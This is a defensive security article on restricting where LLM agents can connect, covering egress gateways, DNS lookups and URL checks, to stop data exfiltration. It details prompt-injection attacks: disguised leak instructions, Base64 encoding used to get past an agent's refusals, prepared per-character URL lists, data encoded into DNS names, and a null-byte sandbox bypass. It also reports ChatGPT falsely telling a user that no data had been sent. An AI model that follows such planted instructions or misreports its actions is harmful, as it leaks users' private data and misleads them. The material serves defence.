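# Limiting what LLM applications can reach on networks, internal services and APIs to prevent data exfiltration

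## What an LLM application can reach and why it matters when it is hijacked

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email. An LLM application is the software around the model that sends it text and displays or acts on its output. Many applications give the model tools, which are functions it can call to do things like fetch a web page, run code or send a message. When the model chooses and calls tools over several steps, the application is an agent.

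The reach of an LLM application is everything it can contact: hosts on the internet, particular web addresses, services inside a company's network, and the operations of APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of requests that one program accepts from another). Reach matters for security because outsiders can sometimes take over the model through the text it reads, and can then use whatever the application can use. A common aim is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Limiting reach defends against this after a takeover by leaving the model few places to send data.

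### A summary that leaks

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read their mailbox and send mail to summarise a web page. The page's author has planted a sentence claiming that the user wants their private data sent to a certain address. The assistant passes the page's text to the model along with the request, and the model may well call the email tool, even though the user did nothing careless. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains the problem with almost the same example. Prompt injection, a term Willison coined, is text from an attacker that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content the application reads, such as this web page.

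The model complies because the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, the fetched page and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers mark where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned in training to give them some weight.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which parameterised queries fixed. In these queries, a program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the values, so it treats a command inside a value as data and doesn't run it. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that language models have no equivalent.

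*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested the page-summary case in a laboratory experiment. The agent held a fake secret and a policy that allowed it to send the secret only to one trusted host. Its tools only recorded what the model tried to do. An attack counted as a success if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the poisoned one. OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials covering ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then disguised the same leak as routine data handling, for example as a checksum that the outgoing request supposedly needed, and two of the disguises worked in every trial.

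In a more telling follow-up test, Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality policy, and the success rate of the disguised attacks rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, a gap small enough to be noise. The policy had barely any effect. The model treated the planted text as part of its task and followed it. But gpt-4o did withhold the secret when the planted text called it a credential.

That model dates from 2024, and figures for newer ones depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported results from the system card (a laboratory's own account of a model and its safety tests) that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1%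 with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the first thirty would almost certainly succeed, so the model probably resisted every attempt in some of the test situations.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026), and today's rates may be lower. Still, an attacker who can plant text in many places gets many attempts and needs only one to work.

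Incident counts offer some evidence on the other side. In August 2026 OWASP (2026), a nonprofit whose free security guidance many auditors treat as a baseline, published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. For the first time, the ranking drew partly on real incidents, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. Respan reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten by raw incident count. It stayed in first place because the community vote carried three quarters of the weight. The project's leads attribute the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. They may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom tried it, and incident totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

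Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the practical advice in the new edition of the OWASP list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can make an agent with all three send them its user's data. Removing any one prevents this theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, doesn't read the attacker's instructions, or can't send the data out. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, OWASP now cites the trifecta as a check to run before deployment.

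A developer could in principle remove any of the three, but access to private data is often the reason for having the assistant, and untrusted content is hard to avoid once an assistant reads email, search results or shared documents. That leaves outward communication, which ordinary software can also control without relying on the model's judgement. A program that checks a destination against a list gives the same result however persuasive the untrusted content is.

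In an experiment by Rahman and Kim, an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others ("default deny"), stopped every attack. A guard that checked outgoing text for the secret failed whenever the model encoded the secret with ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. A published method of training models to ignore injections still let 32.5% of attacks through.

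The paper describes the allowlist's perfect score of 0% as "by construction", because the score counts deliveries to untrusted hosts and the allowlist refuses exactly those. The result shows that clever wording and encoding cannot get past a destination check, but it is little evidence of whether a real application has other ways to send data out that the check doesn't cover.

Willison lists reported attacks on well over a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave, which presumably left the models about as easy to hijack as before.

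Those fixes do not help people who assemble their own set of tools. Willison particularly worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools from different makers into one assistant. Each tool may be harmless alone, but a mailbox reader from one maker and a web fetcher from another together complete the trifecta, and neither maker can notice.

Removing the outward leg is also harder than it sounds. Willison observes that an attacker can send data out through any tool that can make a web request, whether the request calls an API, loads an image or follows a link that the user clicks. In May 2025, the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, was found to supply all three legs by itself. It could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed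 what it had read. The data never went to a suspicious host because it was both read from and exposed on GitHub.

A hijacked application can do harm besides theft. Another of Willison's examples is an email with instructions for the assistant to forward password-reset messages to an outsider and then delete them from the inbox. A limit on outward communication stops the forwarding but not the deletion.

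### Borrowed authority

Conventional access control does little in these cases because the hijacked assistant is a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing it. An attacker who plants text in a web page does not need the password to the victim's mailbox, because the assistant already has access. As HackerDNA describes it, the assistant runs with the user's credentials and does the attacker's work. When the mail server checks whether the assistant may read the messages, it correctly grants access, but the check cannot distinguish the user's requests from the attacker's.

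The standard response is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its present task needs. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives an example close to the one above, a tool that summarises email. The tool only needs to read mail, with the permissions of the user who asked. If it can also send mail, it has what OWASP calls excessive functionality. If it runs under a powerful account of its own, it has excessive permissions, and an attacker may be able to send mail as any user. If it sends mail without asking first, it has excessive autonomy, and nobody gets the chance to stop it. OWASP groups all three under Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list.

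Limiting an agent to the permissions its task requires makes the trifecta rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because some reasonable tasks require all three parts. For example, a user might ask an agent to read their mail, look up the companies that wrote to them, and reply. In such cases, somebody has to decide which destinations the agent may contact, and when.

### What OWASP recommends, and for what reason

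The best-known wording of the advice to limit reach comes from OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, even though that entry is mainly about people who make a model do too much work to take a service down, run up its owner's bill or copy the model by querying it. The sixth of its fifteen mitigations, "Sandbox Techniques", is to restrict the model's access to "network resources, internal services, and APIs". OWASP says the restriction covers insider risks and also governs how much data and how many resources the application can access, which makes it a "crucial control mechanism to mitigate or prevent side-channel attacks".

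OWASP does not explain how this would prevent side-channel attacks. The same entry mentions such attacks in two other places, both about theft of the model itself. In one, attackers exploit the way an application filters its input to harvest the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and details of its architecture. In the other, an attacker gets past the filters and sends information about the model to a remote machine the attacker controls. A limit on outgoing connections could plausibly block that transfer, but the transfer is ordinary exfiltration, which most security researchers would not call a side channel.

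RAND, a research organisation, repeats the recommendation almost word for word in its tables of security controls but gives it a different purpose, "to mitigate insider threats". It matches the control to excessive agency, insecure plugins and server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack that makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. It does not match the control to side channels or to model theft, though it lists model theft beside several other controls. RAND's pairing is easier to defend because the three threats it does match all involve an application contacting something it should not, which the control directly restricts.

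The sentence about side channels comes from the 2025 edition, and it is safest to attribute it only to that edition. The entry is LLM06:2026 in the 2026 list. According to Invicti, it now focuses on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation, and recommends spending caps, cost controls that count tokens, and automatic cut-offs for runaway agents. The summaries of the entry by Invicti, Respan and Citadelo don't mention network restrictions or side channels, but they could easily have left out one sentence from a 122-page document.

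Both subjects do appear under other entries. For Excessive Agency, Citadelo reports advice to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that fetches any web address. Respan reports that Sensitive Information Disclosure now includes leaks through response timing, token length and cache behaviour, and that developers should treat each of these as an output.

### Three things people call a side channel

Whether limits on reach prevent "side-channel attacks" depends on which of three quite different things the phrase means.

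Data often leaks through an ordinary means of communication that the developer overlooked. For example, many chat windows automatically load any image that the model's answer links to. If the image address points to an attacker's server and contains private data, the user's browser sends that data to the attacker when it requests the image. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP edition now lists such automatic fetching as an exfiltration channel. Because the leak is an ordinary request to a host, a developer who remembers this channel can block it.

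A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a hijacked component deliberately uses to send data. The usual example is a domain name system (DNS) lookup, which a computer makes to find a host's numerical address before connecting to it by name. The query can reach a server that the attacker runs, so a secret written into the name reaches the attacker even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Limits on reach can stop this if they cover lookups as well as connections.

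In the strict sense, a side channel reveals information through timing, traffic size or resource use rather than through a message the system sends. An observer can exploit one without hijacking the application. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes researchers who inferred the topics of conversations by watching network traffic. For many models, they could identify conversations on a sensitive subject such as money laundering with no false alarms, while finding 5% to 20% of them. They found that padding messages with random data, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets each weakened the attack, but none gave complete protection.

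*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes another kind, which does not require seeing the victim's traffic. LLM services cache the results of earlier computation and reuse them when the same text appears again. Reused results come back faster, so an attacker who times the responses can test guesses about what another user has typed. In both cases the application communicates only with permitted destinations, so an allowlist does not prevent the leak.

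### Routes out and the controls aimed at them

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can use. Egress is the traffic that leaves the environment in which the application runs. All egress must pass through a gateway, a proxy that enforces the allowlist. The gateway sits outside the agent's sandbox because a hijacked agent that can run code might otherwise switch the check off. Requests from the user's browser do not pass through the gateway, so developers restrict them with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a header sent with a web page that limits the hosts from which the browser may load images and other resources.

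| Route | How data gets out | Control aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The agent sends data to an attacker's host in a web request or a message | Allowlist at a gateway; limits on the exact addresses the agent may open |
| Name lookup | The agent looks up a host name with data spelled into it | No free lookups from the sandbox; the gateway resolves permitted names only |
| Rendered image or link | The browser or a preview service loads an address that contains data, or the user clicks on it | Content Security Policy; removal of outside images and links from the output |
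| Internal service | The application queries a service closed to the attacker, which yields credentials or passes data on | Blocks on internal addresses; network segmentation; narrow credentials |
| Write to a shared service | The agent posts data on a permitted service, in a place the attacker can read | Narrow tool permissions; human approval before a write |
| Observable timing or size | An observer measures traffic or response delays and infers the content | Padding and batching; separate caches for separate users |

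## Network gateways and name lookups

A gateway can enforce an allowlist only if the agent has no other way onto the network, so the sandbox around the agent matters as much as the list. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes such a setup in detail for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, works in much the same way.

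### One request, step by step

When a coding agent installs a package, a program in its sandbox connects to the host that stores it. OpenShell forces this traffic through a gateway by giving the sandbox its own network namespace, a Linux feature that provides a group of processes with a private set of network connections. The namespace's only connection leads to the gateway. Programs are usually directed to a gateway by a setting, which a hijacked agent could ignore or change, but here its traffic still couldn't reach anything else. Anthropic uses the same Linux feature, and on macOS it has the operating system block every connection except the one to the gateway.

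The operating system has to enforce network limits because agents write and run code. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it starts but can't monitor it once the call launches another program. The application might approve a harmless-looking build script that then opens a network connection. A rule in the operating system covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

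The program now asks the gateway for a connection to a named host on a port, a number that identifies one service on the receiving machine. The gateway compares the host and port with its list. OpenShell also checks which program is asking and which other programs launched it. It gets the program's file path from the kernel, the core of the operating system, rather than from the program itself. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of the file on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. This check would presumably not detect a file that an attacker replaced before its first use.

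NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that a connection is allowed only if its destination and program match within the same block of the policy. In an example from NVIDIA, the Python package installer may contact the Python package index but not GitHub's API, while the agent may contact GitHub's API but not the package index. A script that the agent has just written therefore can't use the installer's permission to connect directly. It may still be able to launch the installer, so the protection depends on what an attacker can make the installer send.

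If these checks pass, the gateway looks up the host's IP address. It then connects, unless the address belongs to an internal machine that the policy does not list.

A gateway that decrypts traffic can also check each web request's method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting data, and its path, the part of the address after the host name. A policy could allow the agent to read from one directory of a site and do nothing else there. When a request breaks such a rule, the gateway returns an error and logs the attempt, although OpenShell only logs violations of method and path rules until the operator turns on enforcement.

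Under this design, programs that ignore the gateway setting can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to a listed host, according to Anthropic. These programs include most database drivers and plain ssh, a tool for logging in to remote machines. Users can exclude such a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full network access.

A gateway also protects only what runs behind it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages and MCP servers on the user's machine run outside it, so the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit them. Anthropic advises running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. NVIDIA's red team likewise wants the restrictions to cover everything the agent does, not just its command-line tools.

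### What an unopened connection hides

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A gateway that doesn't decrypt this traffic can detect which host and port the program requested and how much data passes, but it can't distinguish reading a page from uploading a customer database. NVIDIA warns that once the gateway allows such a connection, an agent can send any data through it.

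A program can sometimes get past a gateway that checks host names by using a technique called domain fronting. Many websites share the machines of a large hosting network, so the program can name a permitted site to the gateway and then, inside the encrypted request, ask for a different site on the same network. Anthropic acknowledges that this may work against Claude Code's default gateway, which relies on the name the program supplies. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolated containers, gives the same warning about its own sandbox and calls the problem "inherent to HTTPS proxying".

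A gateway that leaves traffic encrypted can't see which site is named inside a request, but one that decrypts it can compare that site with the one it approved and refuse the request if they differ. For users who need stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a custom gateway that decrypts and inspects traffic.

To decrypt traffic, the gateway has to impersonate the destination. Websites prove their identity with certificates, which programs accept if they trust the issuer. OpenShell creates a new issuer for each sandbox and installs it there as trusted, so programs in the sandbox accept the gateway's certificates as the real site's. The gateway keeps one encrypted connection to the program and another to the site, and decrypts the traffic between them. It can therefore read any passwords and documents in the traffic it decrypts, as could anyone who broke into it. Some connections fail when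 intercepted this way, for example when a server requires the program's own certificate, and NVIDIA advises leaving those encrypted.

Restricting request methods protects against data theft less than it appears to, because even a GET request can carry data in its address. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes a read-only mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It permits GET and two similar methods, and blocks general-purpose tunnels because the gateway can't check whether the traffic inside is read-only. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), a promotional page, suggests allowing GET on a necessary API and blocking POST and PUT, which an agent could use to exfiltrate data. Such rules stop a hijacked agent from changing things on a permitted service, but not from sending a secret there in a GET request.

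### Redirects

A web server can answer a request by redirecting the program to another address. Most browsers and download tools follow redirects automatically, which defeats any control that checks the address only once, before the download begins. An attacker can use an open redirect, a page on a legitimate site that forwards visitors to whatever address the link specifies. The agent requests the page on a permitted site, and the redirect sends it to the attacker's host with the stolen data in the address. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) lists open redirects, hijacked subdomains and compromised legitimate sites among the ways around an allowlist.

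A gateway that handles every connection blocks most redirects to unapproved hosts without special rules, because the program has to request a new connection to reach a new host, and the gateway checks that host like any other. Redirects are more dangerous when the check is inside a tool. A page-fetching tool, for example, might check the requested address against a list and then pass it to a software library that follows redirects automatically. The developer has to turn off this automatic following and make the tool check each new address the same way it checked the first.

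A redirect can also lead to another path on the same host, and the program may then reuse its existing connection. A check made only when the connection opened would miss the new path, so if the policy permits only certain paths, the gateway has to decrypt the traffic and check every request.

### The Silent Egress experiment

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often a poisoned web page could make an agent send out data. They studied the link previews that many assistants fetch automatically. When a user mentions a link, the assistant passes the page's title and hidden description to the model, though the user may never see either.

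Lan and colleagues' agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model with 7 billion parameters. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the model's context contained a fake secret. The researchers varied where on the page they planted the instruction (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times. They counted an attack as successful if a request arrived at their collection server, regardless of what the model wrote to the user.

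The server received requests in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 120 further runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted it. The final answer looked benign in 95% of the successful attacks, so software that checked only the answer would have missed them. Redirects on the way to the page barely changed the success rate, which was 0.88 without them and 0.89 with them. When the agent reached the page directly and was told to send the whole secret, the instruction worked in at least 96.7% of runs, wherever it was placed.

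The four-piece version is meant to evade filters that search outgoing requests for secrets. Each request contains only a few characters, which could pass for routine technical data, and the attacker joins the pieces afterwards. A filter that examines one request at a time can't recognise the secret because no request contains all of it. An allowlist blocks each request because its destination isn't on the list.

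Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable. The results for each configuration imply that requests arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the page asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when it asked for pieces. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 96.7% of the whole-secret runs but only 26.3% of the split ones. Lan and colleagues treat that drop as a gain in stealth, though some of it may be due to a small model failing to follow a complicated instruction. They define a measure of how often all four pieces arrived, which would help show how much, but none of their results tables includes it.

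Their results for split secrets also contradict their definition of Leak@k, which is the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first k requests. Because the first three requests include the first one, Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1, but they report a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. Either their software calculated something other than the definition or one of the numbers is wrong, so their reported 84% reduction in Leak@3 should carry no weight.

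Lan and colleagues then tested each defence 30 times on one configuration, in which the agent reached the page directly and the body text asked for the whole secret.

| Defence | Runs in which a request got out | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| System prompt telling the model never to follow instructions from web content | 20 of 30 | 0.667 |
| Delimiters marking web content as untrusted | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
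| System prompt and delimiters together | 17 of 30 | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 of 30 | 0.000 |

The delimiters had no effect alone, and the difference between 20 runs and 17 is too small to show that they helped in combination. The allowlist blocked the model's requests, but the model was still hijacked and tried to send the secret in every run.

As in Rahman and Kim's experiment, the allowlist scored perfectly because of the design. Lan and colleagues chose a domain for the attacker that no reasonable list would include, so the score doesn't measure how often a real company's list contains a host that an attacker could use. They also caution that allowlists are harder to deploy than their result suggests.

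They also report a score of 0.000 for what they call redirect detection, and their abstract recommends "redirect-chain analysis" based on these tests. But the configuration they tested contained no redirects. The defence is a pattern filter that blocks bare numerical addresses, certain domain endings such as .xyz, and paths containing words like "steal" or "collect". The sample attacks in the paper send data to a path called "collect", so the filter was likely to catch them, but an attacker could choose a less suspicious word.

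Filters that inspect content gave stranger results. When one that blocks random-looking strings was active, the model stopped trying to send anything. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when monitored this way. But the filter they describe examines web addresses only after the model has written them, and they don't mention telling the model about it. An unreported difference between the test conditions seems a more likely explanation.

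It is uncertain how far the 88.1% figure applies to other models. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably. Rahman and Kim's results with gpt-4o are mixed. The model resisted open instructions but followed disguised ones, and the sample attack in *Silent Egress* uses a similar disguise, presenting the leak as a connectivity check. The set-up also favoured the attacker, as Lan and colleagues say, because the secret was in plain view and there was almost no system prompt. It would therefore be wrong to treat the figure as an estimate for products in use.

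Lan and colleagues tested only web requests, not name lookups, which have carried data out of several commercial sandboxes that correctly blocked web requests.

### When the gateway misapplies its own rules

An allowlist also depends on the software that enforces it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers two serious bugs that Claude Code's sandbox had in its first months. The sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025, and until an update on November 26, it allowed all outgoing traffic when users chose a setting meant to block it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, attributes this to a failure to enforce the network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains.

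The researcher Aonan Guan found the second bug, which affected rules that permit every name ending in a certain domain. An attacker could write a host name consisting of the attacker's own host, a null byte and the permitted domain, in that order. A null byte is an invisible character that many system functions treat as the end of the text. The filter allowed the connection because the full name ended in the permitted domain, but the operating system stopped reading at the null byte and connected to the attacker's host.

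Guan says this bug was present from the sandbox's release until April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the bug itself and shipped a fix on March 31, three days before Guan reported it. On either account, the bug lasted more than five months. Guan also complains that Anthropic didn't mention the bug in the release notes or give it a number in the public catalogue of flaws, so users were not told that their sandbox had been open.

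Ordinary testing can easily miss bugs like these because permitted connections still work. Operators also need to test that forbidden connections are refused, including when the list is empty or a name is malformed.

### How a name lookup carries data

A program that needs a host's numerical address queries a resolver, a server that finds addresses for other machines. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it sends the host's full name to the authoritative server for the domain, which the domain's owner controls.

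An attacker who owns a domain can read every new name that anyone looks up under it. A hijacked agent can send stolen data to the attacker by putting the data at the front of such a name and looking up the name. The resolver contacts the attacker's server, so the agent doesn't need to.

The capacity is small but sufficient. A full name can have at most 253 characters, divided by dots into labels of at most 63. Capital and small letters count as the same, which leaves 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen. An encoding that uses 32 of these characters stores five bits in each. If the attacker's domain takes up 14 characters and the dots another four, 235 characters remain for data:

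235 × 5 = 1,175 bits, or about 147 bytes

A 10 KB file (10,240 bytes) then takes about 70 lookups, and a typical password or API key fits into one. Real attacks send less data per lookup because they also need space to number the pieces. In a demonstration by the security company BeyondTrust (2026), each lookup held at most 60 characters of encoded data at six bits per character, or 45 bytes, so the same file would take nearly 230 lookups. Limiting the number of lookups would slow the theft of a large database but do little to protect a password.

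The attacker can also send data back, because their server answers each lookup and the answer can contain part of a command for the agent's sandbox to run. BeyondTrust sent commands three characters at a time, disguised as IP addresses, and opened an interactive session inside a sandbox that supposedly had no network access.

### Sandboxes that blocked connections and still leaked

ChatGPT can analyse a user's files by running Python code in an isolated environment, which OpenAI described as unable to make outgoing network requests directly. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the environment blocked connections but still resolved domain names. A malicious prompt that a user copied from a website could make ChatGPT use these lookups to leak summaries of everything the user wrote afterwards.

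The same attack could be hidden inside a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured by an outside developer. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. When a test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. The user then asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT answered that it had not.

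Before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user what will be sent and where, and asks for approval. According to Check Point Research, no such warning appeared here because the model treated its code environment as unable to send data out. OpenAI had already discovered the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

This is a covert channel by the stricter definitions given earlier, although Check Point calls it a side channel. Limits on network access can stop this kind of channel if they cover name lookups.

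Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had the same gap for a different reason. Its AgentCore service runs code for agents in a sandbox mode that AWS advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported on September 1, 2025 that the sandbox still resolved public domain names. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found this independently and reported it in November. Its researchers expected the sandbox to resolve an AWS address, which it did, but it also resolved google.com.

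AWS had left lookups on because code in the sandbox needed to reach Amazon's file storage service, S3, by name. This only required resolving the names of S3 hosts, but the sandbox resolved every other name on the internet too.

The repair took more than seven months. By BeyondTrust's timeline, AWS deployed a fix on November 1, had rolled it back by November 17, and decided on December 23 to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the channel on April 15. The delay suggests that lookup filtering is hard to add once customers depend on a service, although AWS attributed the rollback only to "other factors".

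Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a flaw that Anthropic fixed and later reintroduced in the hosted environment where Claude runs code. This environment is separate from the Claude Code sandbox on users' own machines. Its gateway blocked web traffic to outside hosts, but the name lookup happened before the gateway's check, so lookups still got out. Zenity reported this on November 28, 2025, and confirmed on December 12 that the channel was closed. When its researcher retested months later, lookups were getting out again because a newer deployment had brought the flaw back. Zenity reported the recurrence on May 29, 2026, but Anthropic already knew about it from another researcher.

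Claude Code had an earlier problem with name lookups, before it had a sandbox. It asked the user's permission before running most commands, but ran those on a list of supposedly safe ones without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on a security blog, shows that the list included ping and nslookup, which look up any name they are given. Text hidden in a source file could make the agent read a developer's API key and put it into a name to be looked up. Anthropic received the report on May 26, 2025 and had fixed the problem by June 6. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the problem to an overly broad list of safe commands. The list was based on what commands are usually used for, and name lookups are usually harmless.

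### Letting only the gateway resolve names

Blocking DNS lookups from the sandbox keeps an attacker from using them to send data out. Programs in the sandbox can still reach permitted hosts, because they can give the gateway a host's name and let it find the address. The gateway looks up a name only if it is on the allowlist, so it never sends a DNS query for an attacker's unlisted domain.

NVIDIA documents this order of events for OpenShell, and Anthropic documents it for Claude Code. In Claude Code's sandbox, a program that tries to resolve a name by itself gets an error, because lookups usually use the UDP protocol and the sandbox lets no UDP traffic out.

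The order is essential, as Anthropic's hosted environment showed, and so is the list. NVIDIA's red team recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers, but this helps only if those resolvers refuse names that are not on the list. In the ChatGPT case, according to Check Point Research, the data left through legitimate resolvers, which passed the queries on as normal to the server responsible for the domain.

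If the sandbox must do its own name lookups, a filtering resolver is the next best choice. AWS, for example, pointed Unit 42 to a mode in which the customer controls the network and can add a firewall for name lookups. The customer then has to configure that firewall to refuse any name not on an allowlist, because a firewall that blocks only known malicious domains would miss one that an attacker had just registered.

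Operators can test whether name lookups leave the sandbox by looking up a name under a domain they own and watching that domain's authoritative server. They need to check the server because the error inside the sandbox is misleading. In both BeyondTrust's and Zenity Labs' tests, the command failed as though the sandbox had blocked it, but the lookup still reached the researchers' server. Operators also need to repeat the test after every update, since a routine deployment brought back Anthropic's flaw.

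Wildcard entries can let data leak even when the gateway resolves every name. An entry that permits every name under a company's domain also permits names that begin with stolen data. Those lookups go to the company's own servers, where an outsider normally can't read them. But if an attacker controls part of the domain, lookups for that part may go to the attacker.

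## Limits on the exact web addresses an agent may open

A coding agent can do most of its work with access to a few hosts, such as a package index and a code repository. But an assistant that researches questions on the web, such as how hotels compare or what a new regulation means, has to open sites that no developer could have listed in advance. One of those sites may belong to an attacker.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of well-known sites isn't enough to prevent data exfiltration. Redirects can get around the list if the software checks only the first address. A strict list also triggers frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people learn to click through warnings without thinking.

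The alternative is to check the whole address, not just the host. In the simplest theft, the model writes the user's data into the path or parameters (named values at the end) of an address on the attacker's site. If the agent can open only addresses that the model didn't compose, the model can't write data into them, but the agent can still visit sites that aren't on an allowlist.

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted versions of this rule, and researchers have found ways around each of them.

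### ShadowLeak and the ban on composed addresses

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that reads sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that starts with an email containing hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read the hidden instructions and followed them. It found an employee's name and home address in another message, put both into a web address on the researchers' server, and opened it.

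At first, the agent refused plain requests to send the data, and it treated the researchers' address as suspicious, searching for it online instead of opening it. The researchers got past this by telling the agent to retry after failures and to encode the data in Base64, a standard format that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. They presented the encoding as a security measure. The attack then worked every time in repeated tests.

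OpenAI had been checking the addresses of images in ChatGPT's answers since December 2023, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that the agent opened by itself. The customer couldn't have added one either, because the requests left from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the customer's network gateway. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

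OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from constructing web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as given and refused to add parameters, even when told to.

### ZombieAgent's prepared list

By late September, Radware had found a way around the ban. The attacker's email now contained 37 ready-made addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The hidden instructions told ChatGPT to convert the stolen text to lower case and open the addresses that spelled it out. The ban didn't apply because ChatGPT didn't alter any of the addresses.

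The attacker also needs to know the order of the characters, so Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. One address meant "a in first place" and another meant "a in second place". Covering 26 letters and 10 digits in ten positions takes 360 addresses.

*ZombieAgent* and a January 2026 news report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, explain the flaw differently. The news report says OpenAI's developers had failed to restrict ChatGPT from appending a single letter to an address. Radware says in *ZombieAgent* that ChatGPT appended nothing, because the email contained every address in full. If Radware is right, a stricter ban on changing addresses would not have helped.

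Radware also made the attack persist across conversations by using ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores information about the user. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses directly from memory, so Radware stored an instruction there telling ChatGPT to read the attacker's email, which contained the addresses, before every reply. Radware reported its findings on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16.

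### Checking addresses against a public index

The repair changed which addresses ChatGPT could open as well as whether it could modify them. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless the links appeared in a well-known public index or fell under another exception.

OpenAI described the general method on January 28, 2026. The company runs a crawler, a program that finds and records public web pages much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the agent opens the address. If not, the software either has the agent try a different site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation and lets the user decide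 whether to open it.

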